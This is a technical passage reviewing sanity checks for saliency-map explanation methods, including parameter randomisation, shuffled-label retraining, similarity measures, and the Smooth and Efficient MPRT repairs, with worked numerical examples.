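Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, make this distinction explicit by calling a perturbation minor if the prediction stays the same and disruptive if it changes. They scale the weights by random noise with a strength of 0.001 for minor perturbations and 2.0 for disruptive ones. They use these perturbations to check evaluation measures instead of saliency methods, but the same distinction applies here. A paper that reports "robustness to parameter noise"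 and one that reports "sensitivity to parameters" may both be describing good behaviour, at different noise strengths.

### Measuring similarity

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores, which ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores.
- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows.
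- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

They used the last two measures only for photographs, because they suit natural images. They also compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise to find out what unrelated maps would score. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. This comparison is equivalent to the random control in a deletion test, and it means a similarity of 0.3 after randomisation isn't just chance.

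Similarity can also fall below zero. *Playing the Network Backward* found a rank correlation of −0.50 for Grad-CAM++ on a randomised ResNet-50, so pixels that had ranked high before randomisation tended to rank low after it. Scores such as one minus the absolute correlation, which *Scaling Vision Models* uses, don't distinguish this reversal from a positive correlation of the same size, because −0.50 and +0.50 both give a score of 0.50.

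### The experiments of Adebayo and colleagues

The main experiment used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights from the output to the input in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time, and recomputed the maps after each stage. They repeated the test on two smaller kinds of network, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). One had two convolutional layers and reached 99.2% accuracy on the digits, and the other had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%.

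The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the networks lost what they had learned. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. Their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomised. When only one layer was randomised, their maps stayed almost the same, whichever layer it was.

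Adebayo and colleagues also tested a related network, Inception v4, trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. After they randomised every weight, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the trained network's map. A doctor could not have told from either map whether the network had been trained.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the Inception v3 maps, the shape of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. SSIM, HOG similarity and the rank correlation of absolute scores also stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

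The multiplication by the input explains this. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are exactly zero, as is roughly true of handwritten digits, and the rest equal 1. Suppose also that we compute two maps of gradient times input, using unrelated sets of random gradients. The product is zero at every black pixel, so both maps rank the digit's pixels first by absolute score and the black pixels last. The rank correlation of absolute scores is therefore about 0.98, even though the order within the digit is random. With signed scores, the black pixels rank in the middle, and each of the digit's pixels is as likely to be on opposite sides of them in the two maps as on the same side, so the rank correlation is zero.

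So the visible digit comes from the input, and the signs come from the network. Adebayo and colleagues don't call this result a pass or a failure. It seems that the signs depend on what the network learned, but that a heat map showing only absolute scores can look convincing even for a network that learned nothing.

The verdicts on the other methods are less certain than they look. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for how much a map must change, and they illustrate the results with only a few images. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar as those of the two methods that failed, so whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure. When Sriram and Conati asked Adebayo about the result, he referred them to later work that found errors in the original code for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The complete lack of change may therefore overstate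 how insensitive these methods are to the model's parameters, although there are also theoretical reasons to expect Guided Backpropagation to partly reconstruct the input. Binder and colleagues have questioned the use of unsigned maps and top-down randomisation, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two modified versions of the test.

### Training on shuffled labels

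Adebayo and colleagues paired the parameter randomisation test with one that changes the classifier's training data. The tester shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trains a network on the shuffled data. The tester then compares this network's saliency maps with those of a network that has the same architecture but was trained on the correct labels, using the same test images for both.

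The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. On new images it did no better than guessing.

This is still a model perturbation test, but the altered network has been trained, so it has learned features, even if they only help it to recognise individual training images. The test therefore shows whether the map depends on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map looks the same when the network is trained on these, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

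As in the first test, the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation maps visibly changed this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input again changed signs but kept the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

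The two networks can reasonably be somewhat similar, since both learned from the same images and may have developed similar edge filters. Any two networks that start training from different random weights should also differ somewhat. A tester can measure this difference by training another network on the correct labels from new random weights and comparing its maps with the first network's. A method passes convincingly only if shuffling the labels changes its maps more than changing the starting weights does.

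### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and classifies the object. A saliency method can therefore explain an object's class score and each of the four coordinates of its box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied parameter randomisation to three detectors, starting from the last layers. They tested Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They computed SSIM and also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the texture had changed and whether the map looked like an edge detector's output.

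The scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. A higher score means more sensitivity to the detector's parameters. All four methods scored 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored only 1.

Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same there. On Faster R-CNN, the randomised maps showed a checkerboard pattern that moved across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the checkerboards looked similar. A method's result on one architecture is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

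Padmanabhan and colleagues also ran the shuffled-label test on a detector that finds marine debris in sonar images. They assigned random classes to the objects and added noise to the box coordinates, then trained the detector until it reached 80% on a standard accuracy measure for the training images. No saliency method failed, although for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity.

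The parameter randomisation results come from only 15 images. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that every method passed because the maps changed, but also that Faster R-CNN failed. They set no threshold in advance, so it is hard to say which conclusion is right.

### Vision transformers

The procedure needs little adaptation for a vision transformer, apart from deciding what to do with the attention weights. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) designed a transformer whose class score is a sum of contributions from separate image patches, which gives a map directly. When they randomised its weights from the last layer back towards the input, the map's correlation with the original fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They conclude that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but the test can't show this, because the misplaced map in the three-feature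 example also changed when the weights did.

*Playing the Network Backward* compares saliency methods on two convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives some of the similarities between saliency maps from before and after randomising all the convolutional and linear layers, with the exceptions described above. The first three columns of numbers are rank correlations of absolute scores.

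| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, HOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| LRP, ε rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 | 0.469 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | constant map | 0.131 | 0.867 |

The gradient did well on the transformer, as it had on Inception v3. Integrated gradients maps again kept some of their structure. KernelSHAP had a low rank correlation but a very high HOG similarity, because it scores whole image segments. These segments follow the outlines in the image, so the same outlines appear in every map, whatever the network has learned.

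The αβ rule of LRP, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, kept more rank similarity on the transformer than any other method in the study. LRP passes relevance back along many routes through the network, so *Playing the Network Backward* also measured how much randomisation changed the distribution over these routes. The distributions before and after randomisation differed about as much as those of two independently randomised networks. The calculation therefore depended on the learned parameters, but much of that dependence disappeared when the method summed the routes into one score per pixel. The study still counts the map as having failed, which seems right, because the user sees only the map.

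### How much change is enough?

Sriram and Conati calculate their overall sensitivity score from single-layer randomisation and give it a fixed threshold:

S = average over images and layers of [1 − SSIM(original map, map with that layer randomised)]

A method passes if S is at least 0.01. This threshold comes from image-quality research in which people rated the similarity of two images as "excellent" if the SSIM was 0.99 or higher. An SSIM below 0.99 therefore counts as a visible change.

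One study tested seven saliency methods on five convolutional networks, with 8 to 19 randomised copies of each network. Every method passed on every network, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The scores of these two methods varied much more between networks than those of the other five, and were lowest on VGG16 and the two ResNets.

The proposal makes results easier to compare, but the threshold is very lenient. Inception v3 has 17 layers in this test. Suppose a method's map stays exactly the same for 16 of them and has an SSIM of 0.8 for the last one. Then S = 0.2/17 ≈ 0.012, and the method passes while ignoring almost the whole network. A per-layer table would reveal this at once. (Sriram and Conati do define a stricter criterion for a single image, which requires a change for every layer.)

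A very high score isn't necessarily good either. LIME got the best possible score, 1.0, on ResNet50. It switches segments of an image on and off at random and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Sriram and Conati suggest that this simple model is very sensitive to changes in the network, but say the result needs more investigation. Randomness in LIME's sampling could also contribute to the score, so it helps to run such methods twice on the unaltered classifier.

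### Access and cost

A model perturbation test requires access to the parameters and permission to change them, so a user can't run one on a classifier that a company offers only as an online service. The user could still make saliency maps with RISE, which needs only the classifier's outputs, and run deletion and insertion tests on them. To find out whether the maps respond to the parameters, the user would have to ask the company to run the model perturbation test.

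With full access, the amount of computation depends mainly on the saliency method. A deletion test with 224 steps needs one map and 224 runs of the classifier per image. A cumulative randomisation test with 17 stages needs 18 maps per image. A gradient map takes roughly as much computation as three runs of the classifier, so 18 maps take the equivalent of about 54 runs, fewer than the deletion test needs. If the maps come from SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies per map, they take the equivalent of about 2,700 runs.

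*Playing the Network Backward* reports per-image times on ViT-B/16 of 0.02 seconds for the gradient, 1.12 for SmoothGrad and 6.71 for KernelSHAP. At these speeds, 17 stages on 565 images would take about three minutes, three hours and 18 hours respectively, and each new random seed would take as long again.

Sriram and Conati needed about a week per network to process 900 images on one consumer graphics card. Padmanabhan and colleagues limited their sample to 15 images because they had to compute separate maps for each detected object, each of its outputs and each level of randomisation.

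The shuffled-label test also requires the training data and at least one full training run. Memorising random labels on a large dataset would take a lot of computation, and the results Adebayo and colleagues show come from their small networks. Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the sonar images partly because training on their main dataset would have taken too long. Still, training one extra network takes far less computation than ROAR, which required training thousands of networks.

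## How altered models mislead and how the test was repaired

In a parameter randomisation test, testers usually count a large change in the saliency map as evidence for the method and a small change as evidence against it. Either reading can be wrong, because a map may change a lot when it is mostly noise, or change little when the altered classifier still does much of what the original did. The result also depends on how the tester prepares and compares the two maps.

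### Signs and scaling

An early version of the test appeared in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It reported that networks with random weights produced maps much like those of trained networks, whether compared by eye or by rank correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this result for integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper ignored the signs of the scores, and it included the black pixels, which get a score of zero whatever the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 handwritten digits:

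| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute scores, without the black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed scores, all pixels | About 0 |

The 0.4 in the middle row is what chance produces when pixel brightness is a factor in both maps, so it does not indicate a partial failure. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424 between their absolute scores. The random control for this method should therefore be the image times random numbers, because using pure noise would misleadingly put the chance level at zero.

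Keeping the signs also changes how the maps look. When Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of an image of an 8 changed sign as they randomised the network. They claim only that the workshop paper hadn't shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they looked at one method on one dataset. Adebayo and colleagues took up the objection in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports signed and unsigned correlations separately.

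Testers often scale each map by dividing it by its largest absolute score before they compute SSIM, but Binder and colleagues object that the largest score is unstable. In a 100 × 100 map, for example, every pixel might score 1 or −1 except for one that scores 10 before randomisation and 20 after it. Dividing by the maximum shrinks the other 9,999 scores to ±0.1 in the first map and ±0.05 in the second, although they have not changed. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the mean squared score, which in this example rises only from 1.005 to 1.020.

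Cosine similarity is misleading for maps without negative scores. If two unrelated maps have the same mean m and the same standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). For scores with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, this is 1/1.04, or 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* reports almost the same value, 0.963, for the maps built into its own classifier after full randomisation. By this measure the maps fail the test badly, because they seem hardly to have changed. But the rank correlation between the patch scores before and after randomisation was negative, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

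### How noise passes the test

SSIM compares two maps, A and B, in small windows. For one window it is

SSIM = [(2μAμB + C₁) / (μA² + μB² + C₁)] · [(2σAB + C₂) / (σA² + σB² + C₂)]

Here μA and μB are the mean scores in the window, σA² and σB² are the variances, and σAB is the covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be high at the same pixels. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fractions stable.

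Binder and colleagues prove a result about this formula, their Theorem 1. If the means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

C₂ / (σA² + σB² + C₂)

The proof is short. The first fraction doesn't contain the covariance and is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because 2ab is never larger than a² + b². The second fraction grows with the covariance, so it is smallest when the covariance is zero.

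For maps scaled from 0 to 1, C₂ is usually 0.0009. If both variances are 0.01, the bound is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.043. Two maps with a correlation of 0.5 have a covariance of 0.005, so the second fraction is 0.0109/0.0209, or about 0.52. A method that returns fresh noise every time therefore gets close to the best possible result, much better than a method whose map keeps some structure.

Bad scaling can raise the same bound. If one extreme pixel compresses the other values into such a narrow range that the variances are only 0.0001, the bound rises to 0.0009/0.0011, and two unrelated maps with equal means have an SSIM of 0.82.

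The noise problem also affects other measures. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for Spearman correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of their critique, but it relies on Spearman correlation, which has the same weakness. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* uses one minus the absolute correlation as its score, so a map of random numbers would also score close to the maximum.

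Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used a related test that compares the maps for two different classes instead of two different networks. They evaluated five saliency methods and a random control on three collections of satellite images. The control scored best on all three, averaging 0.97, while Grad-CAM, the best real method, scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

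Real saliency methods can be noisy too. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble random noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is why gradient maps do so well in the test. After their scaling, two unrelated maps with a mean of zero have a mean squared difference of 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in their experiments. This gives their explanation some support, but a noiseless method whose maps changed completely would also reach 2.

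A tester can easily miss this kind of noise because computing a gradient map twice on the same classifier and image gives the same map. Repeating the run reveals the randomness in SmoothGrad or RISE, but this noise only becomes visible when the image changes slightly.

### What survives when the top layers are random

Top-down randomisation starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their learned weights. Binder and colleagues write the classifier as

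f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the lower layers, which are intact, and g for the upper layers, which are random. If φ doesn't respond to a feature, f can't respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful map must therefore give that feature a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

The classifier 3x₁ + x₂ can be computed in two steps. First, φ computes h₁ = 3x₁ and h₂ = x₂ and drops x₃. Then g adds h₁ and h₂ with weights of 1. For the input (1, 2, 4), the contributions of the three features are (3, 2, 0). If random numbers a and b replace the two weights in g, the contributions become (3a, 2b, 0).

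x₃ has the lowest absolute score in both maps. The rank correlation between the maps is therefore 1 if the other two features keep their order and 0.5 if they swap. If a and b are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, the correlation averages about 0.81. For a map of random scores it would average 0, so that map would appear far more sensitive to the parameters than the correct map.

Binder and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network. They kept VGG-16 intact up to layer 12, randomised everything above it with five seeds, and computed LRP maps. The maps marked the surface of a lake, a person's skin and the grass on a golf course as irrelevant both before and after randomisation. The outline of a fish and the contours of fingers stayed visible. LRP maps of the activations at layer 12, computed without the layers above, already gave the uniform surfaces low scores.

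A ResNet preserves even more when its weights are randomised, because each block adds its result to its input. A block that receives h outputs h + F(h), where F contains the weights. Randomising F still leaves h in the sum, because a link called a skip connection carries h forward unchanged.

Binder and colleagues tested how much this preserves by randomising single layers of a ResNet-34 and plotting all 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores were clearly correlated, so the network was still computing much of the same function. The LRP map barely changed when they randomised a layer in the last block. They then split the map into the part that came through the skip connection and the part that came through the weights. The part from the weights changed a great deal, but it was the smaller of the two.

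If randomising a layer hardly changes a network's output, a faithful map should stay similar. Part of a low score on a ResNet may therefore reflect correct behaviour, which affects any score based on randomising one layer at a time, like Sriram and Conati's. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method that explains how far apart a network places two images. Shuffling the weights of a single layer gave a rank correlation between the original and new maps of about 0.1 for three layers and 0.92 for the fourth. Either the method ignores the fourth layer or shuffling it hardly affected the network's output. Comparing the outputs before and after shuffling would help to decide which.

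*Large activations.* Even without skip connections, the regions with the strongest activations in φ tend to remain important. A neuron in the first randomised layer multiplies each of its inputs by a random weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has a group L of inputs with large activations and a group S with small ones, and every activation in L is at least K times as large as every activation in S. Theorem 2 of Binder and colleagues concerns the chance that S contributes at least as much as L in total. If the weights are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, that chance is at most

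1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(|S| / |L|))

where |S| and |L| are the numbers of inputs in the two groups. For groups of equal size and K = 5, this gives 0.5 − arctan(5)/π, or about 6%.

The 6% holds only if L's total contribution is positive, which the proof assumes. Without that condition, S would have the larger total half the time, because random weights often make L's total negative. For maps of absolute scores, it is more useful to know how often S's total is larger in absolute value, which is about 13% of the time in the same example. The 6% also depends on the sizes of the groups, and rises to 17% when there are nine times as many small activations as large ones.

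Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities for three trained networks, using the activations on 1,000 photographs, and found them low. They were almost zero in some layers of ResNet-50, because at least half of the activations there were close to zero.

The theorem covers only the inputs to one neuron, so extending it to saliency maps takes a further argument. Under gradient times input, Shapley values and one version of LRP, an input that makes a larger positive contribution to a neuron than another input gets a score at least as large. Their maps should therefore remain brightest in the same regions. Binder and colleagues don't prove this for a whole network, but it held for their VGG-16 maps.

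These arguments matter most when the tester randomises only a few layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and found that its own method, SplitLRP, was insensitive to the change. It attributes this to exploding gradients in the method, which may well be right. But all the convolutional layers kept their learned weights, so even a perfect method would have produced somewhat similar maps.

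Training on shuffled labels avoids the problem of intact lower layers if every layer is retrained from random weights. *Unifying VXAI* also lists a version that shuffles only some of the labels. The network can then still learn part of the correct relationship between images and labels, so a faithful map should again stay partly the same.

Most of Binder's team helped introduce LRP, which does badly under top-down randomisation but well when the tester covers parts of the image. This gave them a reason to look for faults in the randomisation test, though readers can check the proofs for themselves.

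### The same method on images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, applied integrated gradients to Inception, an image classifier, and to BERT, a language model that they trained to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They used the method both with and without its multiplier, the factor (x − b) that brings the input into the map.

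On images, the maps made with the multiplier kept the outlines of the picture throughout the randomisation. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and SSIM was almost halved. On text, the maps from both versions changed completely, with a median cosine similarity close to zero.

BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the saliency map adds up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel out, and the list has no outline that could show through in the map. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps for text are more sensitive to a model's parameters than those for images.

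That conclusion depends on the similarity measure, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The Spearman correlations they also computed fell to about zero for both versions on both models, so integrated gradients passes in every case by that measure. Comparing maps with and without the multiplier, as they advise, is useful whichever measure is used, because it shows how much of a map is just the picture.

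They also found that randomising Inception made the maps themselves less accurate. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at a limited number of points between the baseline and the input, and a randomised network's gradient can vary so sharply that these points miss most of the variation. The infidelity of the maps with the multiplier rose from 2.8 to over 12 million, though part of that rise may only reflect larger outputs, since infidelity is a squared error. A map can therefore change because the approximation has failed. For integrated gradients, the tester can easily check this by seeing whether the scores still add up to S(x) − S(b), and should use more points if they don't.

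Results can depend on the data as well as the model. Binder and colleagues cite a study in which methods failed because of the task they were tested on, even though they responded to the model's parameters.

### Smooth MPRT

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two repairs to the original test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Their versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, are both available in the software library Quantus.

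Smooth MPRT tries to remove the noise before comparing the maps. The tester applies SmoothGrad to every method, with N noisy copies of the input, on both the trained and the randomised network, and then compares the two averaged maps:

similarity( (1/N) Σ E(f, x + ηᵢ, c), (1/N) Σ E(f′, x + ηᵢ, c) )

Here f′ is the randomised network and ηᵢ is the noise added to copy i.

In principle, averaging can change the measured correlation a great deal. Suppose one tenth of the variance in a method's maps is structure that survives randomisation, and the other nine tenths is unrelated noise. The correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation is then 0.1, so the method appears to pass clearly. If the noise is independent from copy to copy, averaging over 50 copies divides its variance by 50, and the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 9/50), or about 0.85. If no structure survives randomisation,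 the correlation stays at zero however many copies are averaged.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The results changed sharply up to 50 copies and very little after that, so they recommend 50. The similarity rose strongly for gradient maps and SmoothGrad but hardly at all for Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule of LRP, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

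The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell by only about a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain a small part of the differences between methods. Averaging more copies wouldn't change this much, since the results had already levelled off.

The repaired test needs 50 times as many maps as the original. It also evaluates something other than what the user sees, because a user looking at a single gradient map sees the noise too, and it is debatable whether a test should exclude that noise. The repair also blurs the difference between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

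### Bottom-up randomisation

Smooth MPRT also randomises the layers from the input upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested. This destroys the learned features immediately, so no intact φ remains to pass them on.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues compared top-down and bottom-up randomisation. In both, the network's accuracy fell to chance as soon as they had randomised one layer, but SSIM fell faster with bottom-up randomisation, and the methods' scores were closer together. Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule had seemed almost unaffected in the top-down test, but their maps clearly changed in the bottom-up one. The methods ranked almost the same in both tests.

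The accuracy result shows that chance-level accuracy is not enough to confirm that randomisation worked, because the same regions of the image can still drive the network's outputs.

Bottom-up randomisation can also mislead, because a method that ignores g can pass it. Suppose a method shows only the activations of φ. In the three-feature example its map is (3, 2, 0), which happens to be correct. Randomising φ changes the map, so the method passes at the first step. But it would return the same map for every possible g, including one that computes the score of a different class. Only the top-down test reveals this, so it is worth running both tests, as long as the tester expects a faithful map to change only partly in the top-down test.

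### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is, and asks whether complexity rises when the whole network is randomised:

score = [H(map after) − H(map before)] / H(map before)

H is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. The tester sorts the scores into B bins, takes the share pᵢ of pixels in each bin, and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

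H is zero if all the pixels fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all the bins. Hedström, Weber and colleagues use 100 bins.

For example, suppose a map has eight pixels and four bins. Before randomisation, six pixels are in the lowest bin and two other bins have one pixel each. The shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 1.06 with logarithms to base 2. After randomisation, each bin has two pixels and the entropy is 2. The score is (2 − 1.06)/1.06, or about 0.88.

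This test needs only two maps per image, keeps the signs and doesn't require choosing an order of layers. Two maps of fresh random numbers have about the same entropy, so noise scores close to zero and no longer has an advantage.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues ran the repaired test on ten saliency methods and a random control, using ImageNet and two datasets of small images. No method was consistently best. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. The random control always ranked lower than it had in the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε rule of LRP.

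They then checked how reliable all three tests are, using minor and disruptive perturbations of the input and the weights. A reliable test's scores should barely change after a minor perturbation but change clearly after a disruptive one. The reliability score runs from 0 to 1. They measured it for four sets of saliency methods on each of four combinations of data and network. The averages are:

| Data and networks | Efficient MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Original MPRT |
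|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothes, small networks | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

One of the two repairs scored highest in each of the 16 settings, but often by less than the uncertainty. The advantage of Efficient MPRT comes almost entirely from the small networks. On ImageNet, the three tests are about equally reliable, and none scores close to 1. Reliability here means only consistency, so a test could score well and still measure the wrong thing.

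### Must a faithful map become more complex?

Efficient MPRT assumes that the entropy of a faithful map must rise when the network is randomised. A randomised network spreads its probability over many classes, which raises the entropy of its output, so a faithful map should contain less information. But the output's entropy measures uncertainty between classes, while the map's entropy measures how varied the pixel scores are, so one can rise without the other. In the experiments, no method produced maps whose entropy followed that of the network's output.

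The histogram also doesn't record where the scores are. If a map highlights the left half of an image before randomisation and the right half afterwards, it has changed completely, but its entropy may be the same. In the three-feature example, the correct map changes from (3, 2, 0) to (−1, 4, 2). With narrow bins, each score has its own bin both times, so the entropy is unchanged and the test result is zero. The template (3, 2, 1), which doesn't depend on the classifier, also gets zero. Three features are too few for a realistic histogram, but a large map can have the same problem.

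A faithful map can even become simpler. When *Playing the Network Backward* fully randomised a ResNet-50, the network's output no longer depended on which segments of the image were visible. KernelSHAP and LIME therefore gave every segment the same score, which was correct. A constant map has an entropy of zero, so Efficient MPRT would give both methods −1, the lowest score there is. (*Playing the Network Backward* treats a constant map as having a similarity of 0 to the original, which counts as a complete change.)

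The score also depends on the map's starting entropy. In the example with four bins, a map whose entropy rises from 1.06 to 2 scores 0.88, while one that starts at 1.9 can't score more than 0.05, even if every pixel changes. This favours methods that produce sparse maps of the trained network over those that produce noisy ones. If the bins are equally wide, an extreme pixel can also distort the result, because it stretches the range and crowds the other pixels into fewer bins.

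A clear rise in entropy is still good evidence that a method depends on the parameters, since a method that ignored them would score exactly zero. A score near zero is much harder to interpret.

### Tests of the repairs since 2025

Klotz and colleagues ran Efficient MPRT on their satellite images as one of ten evaluation measures. Its reliability score was 0.68, computed in the same way as in the table above. Only one measure did better, a stability measure with 0.79. The two input perturbation measures got 0.56 and 0.60. So Efficient MPRT was reasonably consistent on data for which nobody had designed it. Its scores for the saliency methods were less reassuring:

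| Method | European scenes | Asian farmland and towns | Chinese scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random control | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Occlusion slides a grey or black square over the image and records how far the class score falls. Only DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM beat the random control on all three datasets, while LIME did not beat it on any of them.

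By the formula, the random control should score about zero, so Klotz and colleagues may have rescaled the values, and it is safer to compare numbers only within a column. LIME's poor result is probably due in part to the histogram. Their version of LIME divides each image into 15 segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score, so a map has at most 15 different values before and after randomisation, and its entropy cannot rise much. A low score is therefore weak evidence that LIME ignores the parameters.

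The repairs also add settings that the tester must choose. Smooth MPRT adds the amount of noise and the number of copies, and Efficient MPRT adds the number of bins. *The Price of Freedom* shows that minor changes to such settings can substantially alter the results of evaluations like these.

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a broader measure, centred on how well an explanation aligns with its model. In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) describe current evaluation methods as fragmented and difficult to calibrate. Their measure is a sensible direction because a faithful map should change about as much as the classifier's computation does, and neither Smooth MPRT nor Efficient MPRT measures how much the computation changes.

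## When the two tests disagree about the same method

Guided Backpropagation is the best-known method to fail parameter randomisation, and several versions of LRP fail it too. Yet when a tester removes the pixels that these methods highlight, the class score falls quickly, which suggests that their maps are faithful.

### The comparison

Binder and colleagues ran both tests on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. For the input test, they replaced the 30 square patches with the highest average scores in each map, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. With patches of 15 × 15 pixels, this alters at most 13% of a 224 × 224 image, so the images stay fairly close to real ones. The class probability fell substantially more with Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants than with the gradient,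 gradient times input and integrated gradients.

The model perturbation test randomised the networks from the last layer downwards and used SSIM to measure how much the maps changed. Guided Backpropagation did worse on this test than the same three gradient methods because its maps changed less.

Noise and visible image structure in the maps could produce this reversal even if neither ranking reflected faithfulness. Noise makes two maps less alike, which helps a method in the randomisation test, but it also scrambles the order of the patches, which hurts the method in the deletion test. Visible image structure hurts a method in the randomisation test because it survives randomisation, but helps it in the deletion test because it leads the tester to remove the objects and outlines that most classifiers need. The reversal therefore doesn't show which test to trust, and one has to look at how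 the methods work.

### How Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Critics of Guided Backpropagation say that its maps are partial copies of the input. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and an output layer. At an image patch y, the map is proportional to

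Σ h(vᵢ) · wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0

Here wᵢ is a filter and vᵢ is the weight that connects its response at this patch to the class score. For the gradient, h(v) is v. For Guided Backpropagation, h(v) is v if v is positive and zero otherwise.

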